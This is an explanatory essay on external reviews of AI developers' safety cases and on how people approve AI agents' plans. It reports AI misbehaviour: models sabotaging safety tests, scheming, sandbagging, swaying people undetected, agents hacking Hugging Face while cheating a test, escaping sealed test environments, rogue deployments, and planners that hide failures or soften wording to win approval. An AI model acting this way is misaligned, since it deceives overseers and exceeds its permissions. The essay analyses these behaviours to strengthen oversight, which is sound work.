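Companies that build powerful AI models also write the arguments that those models are safe enough to use, so they are proposers, like the hospital's planners. Since 2025, a few outside teams have publicly reviewed these arguments. One team wrote its own account of how a model could cause severe harm and compared it with the developer's.

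### Safety cases and defeaters

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear energy write safety cases to argue that a system is safe enough to use, and keep them up to date while it is running. A safety case usually has one main claim, smaller claims that together should establish it, and evidence for the smallest claims. For the hospital's weekend move, the main claim might be that no patient will miss treatment because of it. Two smaller claims could support this, that every appointment will transfer and that staff can go back to the old system if some do not. The evidence for the first would be the trial transfer.

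A *defeater* is a reason that would undermine a step of the argument. For example, the trial covered only one clinic, so its success may not carry over to the others, which weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. If the hospital has no way of returning to the old system on Monday, that defeater makes the second claim false. The planner can answer a defeater with new evidence, narrow the claim, or accept the remaining doubt and explain why it is tolerable.

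A list of risks can look complete even when one is missing. A safety case must also include a reason why its smaller claims are together enough to support the main one, and a reviewer can challenge that reason directly.

### Six reviewers and a DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They argued that an AI with such goals could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning it knew enough about its own circumstances to act on them. The model did poorly on 16 tests of these abilities, and they concluded that it lacked both, although they needed to show only that it lacked one.

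Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, a total of roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The published review contains no reply from the company.

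Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. Together, the notes already included many of the faults that the team later worked out in detail, and members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more of them. At the end, the team went back to the notes and found several points that nobody had followed up, including that an AI needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. An approver who has the budget for only one step of this review should probably choose the solitary first reading and keep the notes.

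The team next tried to work out what DeepMind was claiming. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release the model or had published it as research. Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm", and another DeepMind paper left it to society to set the threshold, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. "Internal deployment" was also unclear, since it could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail.

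They then drew a model of the system, because DeepMind had not supplied one. It has eleven components, including the software that feeds the AI its instructions, its memory, its tools, the monitors that watch it, and the people who can stop it. DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model itself. A language model that cannot work out where it is running may still find that information in its instructions or memory.

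Using this model, the reviewers described routes by which the AI could cause severe harm, which they call risk pathways. In one, a misaligned model that helps write DeepMind's software slightly loosens the scoring of a safety test, and a more capable successor passes because of it. Harm could also occur without misalignment. Staff could hand over so much work that they no longer understand their systems well enough to notice a fault, or an employee could give an AI agent too much access, for example by testing it in a supposedly sealed environment that has working passwords and an open internet connection. According to the reviewers, this last kind of accident requires neither stealth nor situational awareness, so it could happen even if DeepMind was right that the model lacked both.

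### Two companies that broke things by accident

DeepMind argued that if human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues looked for cases in which ordinary employees had caused severe harm.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, staff had access to an important system and the usual checks failed, without anyone hiding anything.

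Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a counter-example by their definition. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was worried about deliberate sabotage. But a change that passes review by mistake could also be slipped through on purpose, and a saboteur who only wanted disruption would need little more stealth than CrowdStrike's staff did. A saboteur with a particular aim, such as stealing a model unnoticed, would need much more. The incidents are therefore strong evidence against the claim that severe harm always requires great stealth, but weak evidence against a narrower claim about secret, sustained schemes.

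### Doubts that DeepMind had listed and doubts it had not

The reviewers list 20 defeaters and mark ten of them as ones DeepMind had already noted. Sorting them by the step they attack gives this count:

| Step in the argument | Noted by DeepMind | Added by reviewers | Example of an added defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could not cause severe harm | 0 | 1 | The claim covers far more than scheming |
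| Severe harm takes both abilities | 0 | 5 | Instructions and tools can supply what the model lacks |
| The stealth must be top human-level | 5 | 1 | Nobody has shown that the oversight works |
| The model lacks that stealth | 3 | 1 | Tests of the model alone say little about the whole system |
| The model lacks situational awareness | 2 | 2 | Most of the tests check the same thing |

DeepMind acknowledged weaknesses in its tests and in its comparison between AI and employees. It had admitted, for instance, that AI systems may act too fast for humans to oversee and that a model might deliberately underperform. It listed no doubts about the first two steps, where the reviewers added six. This is only one case, and the doubts are roughly sorted, but it suggests that a proposer who is candid about how well the work was done may still overlook what the work left out. Reviewers may help most by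 asking whether the plan covers the right system and the right kinds of harm.

Some of the ten additions are not strictly omitted risks. One is that DeepMind set a pass mark arbitrarily, and DeepMind itself described some thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". Others are gaps in the evidence. The reviewers found all ten of DeepMind's defeaters, but they had read its list before compiling theirs, so it is unclear how many they would have found unaided.

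The reviewers also found that nine of the 11 situational-awareness tests follow one pattern, in which the model has to notice that it must change a configuration file to finish a task. In their view, only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's claim. They concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model fails at tasks like these, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use. Two of the reviewers also tried a formal method of weighing the evidence, which helped their own thinking but did not produce directly useful results.

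Finally the team wrote three *counter-cases*, complete arguments that DeepMind's conclusion did not follow. In one the team attacked the tests, and in another the reliance on human oversight. In DeepMind's own experiments, AI models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, and these results give little support for relying on those people as a safeguard. In the third, the team argued that testing a product is no substitute for checking the organisation that runs it, because a company under commercial pressure may relax its controls after the tests. Like a devil's advocate, the team criticised DeepMind's case without trying to prove that disaster would follow.

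The reviewers say they adopted the mindset of trying to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. This is a reasonable way to counter the developer's optimism, but a team with that mindset will find gaps in almost any safety case, so its specific objections matter more than its overall verdict. Some of the objections are that the safety case departs from a format that Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped devise. An approver can worry less about those than about the failure to define "severe harm".

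### Reviewers' own pathways first

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers analyse the risk pathways themselves, compare their analysis with the developer's, and assess what the differences mean for the case. They want each reviewer to work alone before the group talks, so that the developer's and colleagues' ideas don't limit their own. They also suggest that reviewers decide which parts of the case are weakest, and how much risk remains, before reading the developer's view of either.

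The reviewers did not quite follow this order themselves, because they had read DeepMind's safety case, with its three kinds of sabotage, before they began brainstorming pathways. They also had little to compare their pathways with, since DeepMind had published no full pathway analysis. Their experience shows that outsiders can produce a different picture from the developer's, but it does not show that the picture is better when outsiders write it first.

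Incidents disclosed later at two other developers have given some support to one of the reviewers' pathways, a badly sealed test environment, which they had described in April 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the real systems of outside organisations. Neither incident seems to have come near the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, and security engineers would have worried about leaky test environments even without the review. But the danger was real, and DeepMind's argument about stealth did not cover it.

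The review appeared about a year after DeepMind's case, too late to inform decisions about Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had limited the case to that model and its immediate successors within four months. The reviewers acknowledge that developers will want a faster cycle and leave open whether one is possible. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early for its missing definitions and asked for the missing documents, instead of spending weeks reconstructing them.

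### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has worked much more closely with a developer. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They examined nine pathways by which this could happen. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and one by METR.

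For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its planned public redactions, along with other materials. METR agreed with the assessment of the risk. It also pointed out that such a review differs from an assessment in which outsiders build their own case for risk or safety. METR started from Anthropic's argument and its nine pathways, much as an approver starts from the risks a planner declares.

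In March 2026, METR published reviews of two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had shared unredacted (METR, 2026). One version was dated 11 February, and METR received the other on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the later version. The reviewers found the report's evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would improve it in places. They expected Anthropic to update the public report to match this version.

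METR (2026) disagreed more sharply in May. It judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support the conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the model's use, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

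METR's most important objection for this subject was that Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but had omitted the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then, which could also contribute to the danger. METR prepared a second review to allow for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) repeats the objection, so METR evidently did not expect the changes to fill the gap.

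METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because there had been no public reports since the model's release that it had automated any key field. Without this later evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. An approver who asked METR only whether the model was acceptably safe would have heard "yes" and missed a serious fault in Anthropic's argument. The fault matters because Anthropic may use the same argument for a more capable model.

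METR has also assessed risks without starting from a developer's report. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about their use (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). It concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. This conclusion is compatible with Anthropic's "very low" risk, though it sounds more alarming, because a small rogue deployment need not lead to a catastrophe. Much depends on who picks the question, since Anthropic assessed how likely a catastrophe was and METR assessed whether the first step towards one was possible.

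### No second team and no list of true risks

None of these reviews had a comparison group. Nobody asked another six people to spend one day reading DeepMind's safety case, so it is impossible to say how much the remaining months added. Nor did anyone have a second team review it using the same method, as the hospital researchers did with their two antibiotic teams, to see how much the teams' lists overlapped.

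There is also no list of the true risks, so it is hard to tell whether the risks reviewers add are real omissions, false alarms or a mixture of both. A model that has caused no disaster may have been safe, or the danger may not have materialised yet, and critics can always think of another way it could cause harm. Developers could make the reviewers' additions easier to judge by recording what happened afterwards, which the managers at Savannah River did not do.

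The amount of work is clearer. Four person-months is about 600 hours, some twenty times what the British cancer centre spent on analysing its lung radiotherapy. The expense is small beside the reviewers' threshold of a billion dollars in losses, but few ordinary plans could justify it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Reviewers who work from documents depend on the developer to disclose what matters. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model also comes too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses the model internally before release. It says such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

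In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic does not share customer data, legally privileged information or some details of its models' design. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

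Anthropic compared the scheme to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside the largest banks. Those examiners have legal authority, whereas an AI company can withdraw its invitation. Evaluators also differ in how independent they are of the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the firm they evaluate. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and computing credit. But Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to act as an evaluator, and Tom's Guide notes that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

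How far embedded evaluators will write their own risk analysis depends on the arrangement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. OpenAI adopted something close to this in November, when it signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms and argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Six Apollo staff will spend four months testing four claims:

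- training did not reward models for subverting their developers;
- strong tests do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Specific claims like these are easier to test than a general assurance of safety, and Apollo can publish the result if one turns out to be false. But they cover only subversion. All four could still be true if an employee gave an agent too much access and it shut down a payment system by mistake. OpenAI's agreement with METR gives the reviewer more freedom, since METR will set its own priorities in looking for misbehaviour that the company's tests may have missed, but only within a single training run that the agreement specifies. METR's work at Anthropic is the closest to an independent risk analysis, because METR can publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and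 safety practices.

Embedding evaluators at a developer lets them learn facts that the developer might leave out of its report, but it also makes it harder for them to form their own view of the risks first. Evaluators who share an office with the company's risk team will soon learn which dangers that team takes seriously and which it considers far-fetched. They could write their own list of risks in their first few days, before their new colleagues brief them, using the model's intended uses and records of past incidents. METR's staff have probably lost that chance at Anthropic because they have reviewed its risk reports for a year, but Hugging Face, which is in early talks to become an evaluator there, still has it.

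## A worked review of an AI-generated plan

Few users of AI agents have outside evaluators. Most read the agent's plan alone and accept or reject it. Studies of how they do this are recent and mostly discouraging.

### How people approve agents' plans now

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the project, writes out the steps it would take, and changes nothing until the user approves. The plan might not list any risks. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 software projects and found 85 saved plans in ten of them. They sorted the recurring sections into nine categories, none of which was risks. The most common were the steps, the files to change and the tests to run. Developers rarely save such plans, and 66 of the 85 came from one project, so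 the sample is weak evidence about plans in general. Still, an approver who wants a list of declared risks will probably have to ask for one.

People also find it hard to tell a good plan from a flawed one. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three had faults. On average, about 87% of the participants who could not edit the plans trusted the sound ones, and about 87% trusted the flawed ones.

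One of the flawed plans put two currency trades into a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped a trade. Nobody who used this plan as written got the right result, yet about five in six trusted it. Trust was more reasonable for the credit-card plan, which usually worked despite its fault. When participants could edit the plans, a few repaired the currency plan, and its success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. On average, participants' edits made the three sound plans slightly worse.

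A good plan did not guarantee success either. For a trip to Japan, the agent wrote a good plan but then usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Only 6% of these runs succeeded without the user's help. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2025, and current models make fewer such mistakes. But when a plausible plan does contain a fault, it is probably no easier to notice.

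In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 spreadsheet users an agent with and without a plan mode. In plan mode, the agent asked questions first, and users made fewer corrections later and preferred the experience, but their finished workbooks were not notably different. A study this small could easily miss a modest improvement, but it gives no reason to treat an approval step as a safeguard just because users like it.

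Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action, such as running a command, but reject 39% of plans. This difference suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they reject the right ones, because a user may reject a good plan just to add a detail.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company then ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published these figures to justify making that check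 the default. The testers may also have cared less than real users would, because they were not working on their own projects.

Knowing about the dangers does not seem to help much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kinds of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, and that difference could easily be chance. Among developers who had heard of security problems with agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may hear of more problems and also approve more, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the link remained.

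Since August 2026 the automatic check has been the default for Claude Code's individual and team subscribers, so the plan may be the last thing a person decides on before the work is done. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, warns that accepting a plan also changes the permission setting. One of the options leaves the rest of the work to the automatic check, so a single click approves both the steps and carrying them out without further questions.

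Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an approver has to judge each step as an expert, foresee side effects, follow the whole plan and remember what the agent has already done, and that current interfaces don't support this much work. Some developers prepare by drafting the plan with the agent, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) calls co-planning. This should prevent misunderstandings, but a developer who helped write the plan will probably overlook some of the same things as the agent.

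### An invented plan to move a database

The company, the agent and all the figures in this example are invented. An online furniture shop stores its customer database in a cloud provider's Frankfurt region, a group of data centres. The shop's AI agent proposes to move it to the provider's Irish region, where the shop's other software already runs, to save £1,500 a month. The plan has five steps:

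1. Copy the database to Ireland and keep the copy up to date.
2. At 2 a.m. on Sunday the 14th, stop all changes in Frankfurt and wait for the copy to catch up.
3. Connect the website to the Irish copy.
4. Run the automatic tests.
5. If they pass, delete the Frankfurt database on Monday.

The agent requests administrator rights in both regions, a server in Ireland and 20 minutes with the website offline. It declares five risks. The copying may take too long, the last few orders may be lost during the switch, the website may stay offline for longer than 20 minutes, and the provider may charge more than expected for moving the data. The newer database software in Ireland may also sort accented names differently, which would disrupt the customer search.

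The approver removes the declared risks from the plan and sends the reviewers only the goal, steps, permissions and resources. The reviewers write their own list of risks before seeing the planner's, because people in the fault-tree experiments gave too little weight to causes missing from a list. That evidence comes from humans, and nobody has tested this rule on real plans. The separation is also imperfect, since reviewers can infer from step 2 that the copy may lag behind.

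The four reviewers are a database engineer, the clerk who sends the monthly invoices, a member of the legal team, and an AI model from a different developer. The approver chose the three people because each knows something the others do not. Experiments with human groups support this choice, since groups that had all the facts about the airline pilots always chose the best one. The choice of the AI model is mostly a guess, because the tests of AI reviewers rarely used a different developer's model to check the planner.

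Each reviewer works alone and is told that it is six weeks after the move, that the move went so badly the shop had to apologise to thousands of customers, and that a mistake in the plan was part of the cause. The reviewers have 20 minutes to write down what happened and mark the reasons that would change the decision. The best evidence for this step is the torpedo experiment, in which human teams that imagined failure found more of the risks the original project had missed. Telling reviewers that the plan was partly at fault is an inference from the basketball study, in which people blamed outside causes for their own failures. It is also only an inference that either instruction improves an AI reviewer's list.

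The reviewers write 19 items, which come to 11 distinct risks after the approver merges duplicates. Four match risks the agent declared (slow copying, lost orders, a long outage and the transfer charge), and the other seven are new. The reviewers miss one declared risk, the one about accented names. The exact numbers are made up, but a result like this would not be surprising, since human teams in hospitals also produced lists that overlapped only partly.

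Until somebody checks them, the seven are only suspicions:

| Risk the agent did not declare | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A contract requires some customers' data to stay in Germany | Query: search the contracts | Real: a hotel chain's contract does |
| The agent deletes the old database before the month-end invoices, which would reveal missing records | Query: look up the invoice date | Real: 16 days too early |
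| Another program still sends records to Frankfurt after the switch | Query: read 30 days of connection logs | Real: a nightly refunds program does |
| Old backups need an encryption key that exists only in Frankfurt | Test: restore an old backup of made-up records in Ireland | Real: it will not open |
| The agent's rights let it delete unrelated databases | Test: delete an empty dummy database with the same rights | Real: the deletion works |
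| The automatic tests pass even if records are missing | Dry run: remove 1,000 orders from a trial copy and run the tests | Real: they pass |
| Nightly backups do not start in Ireland | Dry run: leave the trial copy overnight | False alarm: a backup appears |

The contract search comes first because its result affects the other checks. Even a trial copy of the real customer records in Ireland would break the contract, so the engineer fills the copy with made-up records.

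Six of the seven are real risks that the plan omitted. With the five it declared, that makes 11 known risks. The capture–recapture formula suggests there are one or two more, but there could be many more if everyone tends to miss the same kinds of risk.

Support for checking the items rather than discussing them comes largely from AI models, whose plans improved with a reliable outside checker but not with self-criticism. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) added a review step to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, a test of the connection to an outside service passed only because the software had reused an old answer. Codex with the review step reported that nobody had made a live request, while Codex without it did not mention this. Five illustrative cases can't show how often such a review works, but the shop's tests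 have the same kind of fault.

The engineer runs the checks, not the agent that wrote the plan, because otherwise the approver would again depend on the planner for the facts. This precaution is an inference, but it takes little effort.

The reviewers then read the agent's five risks. The engineer, who had forgotten about accented names, agrees that they could cause problems and adds a test search for "Müller" and "Nuñez". The AI reviewer withdraws its point about backups. No experiment shows that this kind of second pass helps, but without it the reviewers would not have used the information in the agent's list.

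The approver can now revise the plan, restrict what the agent may do, or refuse. Here a bit of each makes sense:

- **Revise.** The Frankfurt database stays available, closed to changes, until two invoice runs have gone through. The agent redirects the refunds program, copies the encryption key, and adds a comparison of record counts to the tests.
- **Restrict.** The agent gets rights over this database and its copy only, without the right to delete either. A person deletes the old one.
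- **Refuse.** The hotel chain's records stay in Germany unless the customer agrees in writing to move them.

The approver also chooses the setting that requires a person's permission before step 3, so that accepting the plan does not turn on automatic approval for the rest of it.

The written record fits on one page. For each risk, including the false alarm, it lists who raised it, what the check found and what the approver decided. It also includes the condition for reversing the decision: if the record counts differ by more than one order in 10,000 on Sunday morning, the shop goes back to Frankfurt. The case for setting this condition beforehand rests on the history of human organisations, not on an experiment. In 2023, for example, Israeli officials had warnings but no agreed sign that would make them act. After the second invoice run, someone adds what happened to the record.

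### A planner that knows more than its reviewers

The agent had read the release notes for the newer database software, and the reviewers had not. As agents improve, they will declare more risks that no reviewer would think of, and more of the problems reviewers raise will be ones the agent has already solved. Reviewers will then help mainly by supplying information the agent cannot obtain, such as the contract in the legal team's files. No experiment has measured how the value of a review changes as the planner improves. An organisation could measure this itself by counting the real risks each review finds that the plan omitted.

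A planner that leaves out facts as well as risks is much harder to deal with. Suppose the agent had already tried the move on a copy, lost 200 orders, and not reported it. The plan would look the same, and four careful readers could not tell. They would need the cloud provider's own log of the agent's actions, in a form the agent cannot edit. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

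Access to the underlying system helps an AI reviewer but doesn't make it reliable. Sun and colleagues deleted 484 conditions from the written requirements of 100 software tasks and left in place the code that implemented them. Eight AI models then read both and tried to name the missing conditions. The best F1 score, out of 1, was 0.56 with a special method of organising the evidence and 0.49 without it. In other tests, on records of real coding sessions, three of the models together cited relevant evidence in 67% of the shortest third of cases but only 42% of the longest third. This drop matters because an agent that works for days produces very long records.

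The approver's own record creates another difficulty. If the agent can read it, its next plan will declare a contract, an invoice date and an encryption key. This is an improvement, and lists of past mistakes have helped AI planners. But if the organisation trains or selects agents by how often people approve their plans, the agents may also learn to use wording that raises fewer questions, such as "retire the legacy environment" for "delete the Frankfurt database". This is an inference, but the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* trusted flawed plans as readily as sound ones, so approval would be a poor signal to train on.

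The approver can change some of the reviewers each time, keep the reviewers' instructions out of files the agent can read, and judge agents by what happened after approval. Reviewers should also look at the commands and permissions, because the agent has less freedom in writing those than in describing the plan. None of this protects against a planner that understands its reviewers well and withholds facts that no log contains. In that case the approver can't rely on the review to find the danger and has to limit the damage the agent can do.

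### Which plans merit a full review

The review of the database plan takes about 15 hours of people's time, or £900 at £60 an hour. The three human reviewers each spend an hour reading and writing, and another half hour on the second pass. The approver needs two hours to compare the lists and one to decide, and the checks take seven and a half hours.

If the worst plausible outcome is the permanent loss of customer records, and that would cost the shop £300,000, the review pays for itself by making the loss 0.3 percentage points less likely. For a plan to reorganise a test database that anyone can rebuild in an afternoon, at a cost of £240, the review would cost more than certain failure. A workable rule compares the two amounts:

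| Worst plausible harm | Review |
|---|---|
| Less than the full review would cost | Automatic checks and a log |
| Up to 100 times the cost | One reviewer lists risks before seeing the declared ones, and somebody does a dry run |
| More than 100 times the cost | Full review |

The factor of 100 assumes that a full review makes the worst outcome about one percentage point less likely. Nobody has measured this effect for plans, so an organisation with its own records should use them to replace the factor.

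To account for reversibility, the approver should include in the size of the harm everything that could go wrong before somebody notices and undoes it. A price change takes a second to reverse, but by then the shop may have sold 5,000 sofas for £1 each. The approver should also add up the harm from repeated small plans, and ask for a test of any promised way to undo a plan. The shop had backups of its database, for example, but they would not have opened in Ireland.

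It is often worth changing the plan before reviewing it. If the Frankfurt database stays available for two invoice runs, the worst outcome the approver can foresee may fall from £300,000 to £20,000, and the plan then needs only one reviewer and a dry run. But this estimate includes only known risks. Without the legal reviewer, the approver would not have counted the risk of breaking the promise to keep data in Germany, and a breach can't be undone. Plans that move personal data, money or access rights should therefore get the next stricter level of review.

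Others give similar advice without a threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations using agents match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action, and that developers use evidence of an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval. In its study of real sessions, Anthropic graded harm from 0 (fully reversible, on the user's own machine) to 10 (irreversible, to a whole company), and gave deleting rows from a live database a 7. Anthropic promotes automatic approval but still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. All of this is advice and opinion, but people with quite different interests agree on it.

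### Checklists and automatic validators

A fixed checklist takes a few minutes. Abubakar and colleagues suggest a very light one, under which a plan is probably underspecified if it lacks steps, file locations or tests. The database plan would pass. A checklist based on the shop's earlier moves might do better. It could cover encryption keys, backups and other programs, which would have raised three of the reviewers' seven new risks, including the false alarm. It would probably not have mentioned a hotel chain. Checklists for known hazards helped the strongest AI planners in the simulated kitchen, so the agent should have one while it writes. Human reviewers should see the checklist only after their first pass, for the same reason that they should not see the declared risks.

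An automatic validator is stricter. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran one on their models' plans, and one of its rules required a server to have spare capacity before taking on more load. A validator with that rule would reject any plan to put the database on a full server, however many plans it checked. But somebody has to write the rules first, and the validator would accept a move that broke the contract unless a rule required those records to stay in Germany.

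Standing permissions take even less effort, because the user decides only once. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of these seven. People who first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never", blocked only 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Nothing real was at stake, and assignment to the groups was not fully random, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

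For a third group in Yan's experiment, an AI model allowed harmless actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but people still approved 46% of them. An automatic check can therefore still fail if a person makes the final decision. The shop's engineers should set the validator to block any database deletion in Frankfurt until the second invoice run is complete, rather than refer it to a tired approver at 2 a.m.
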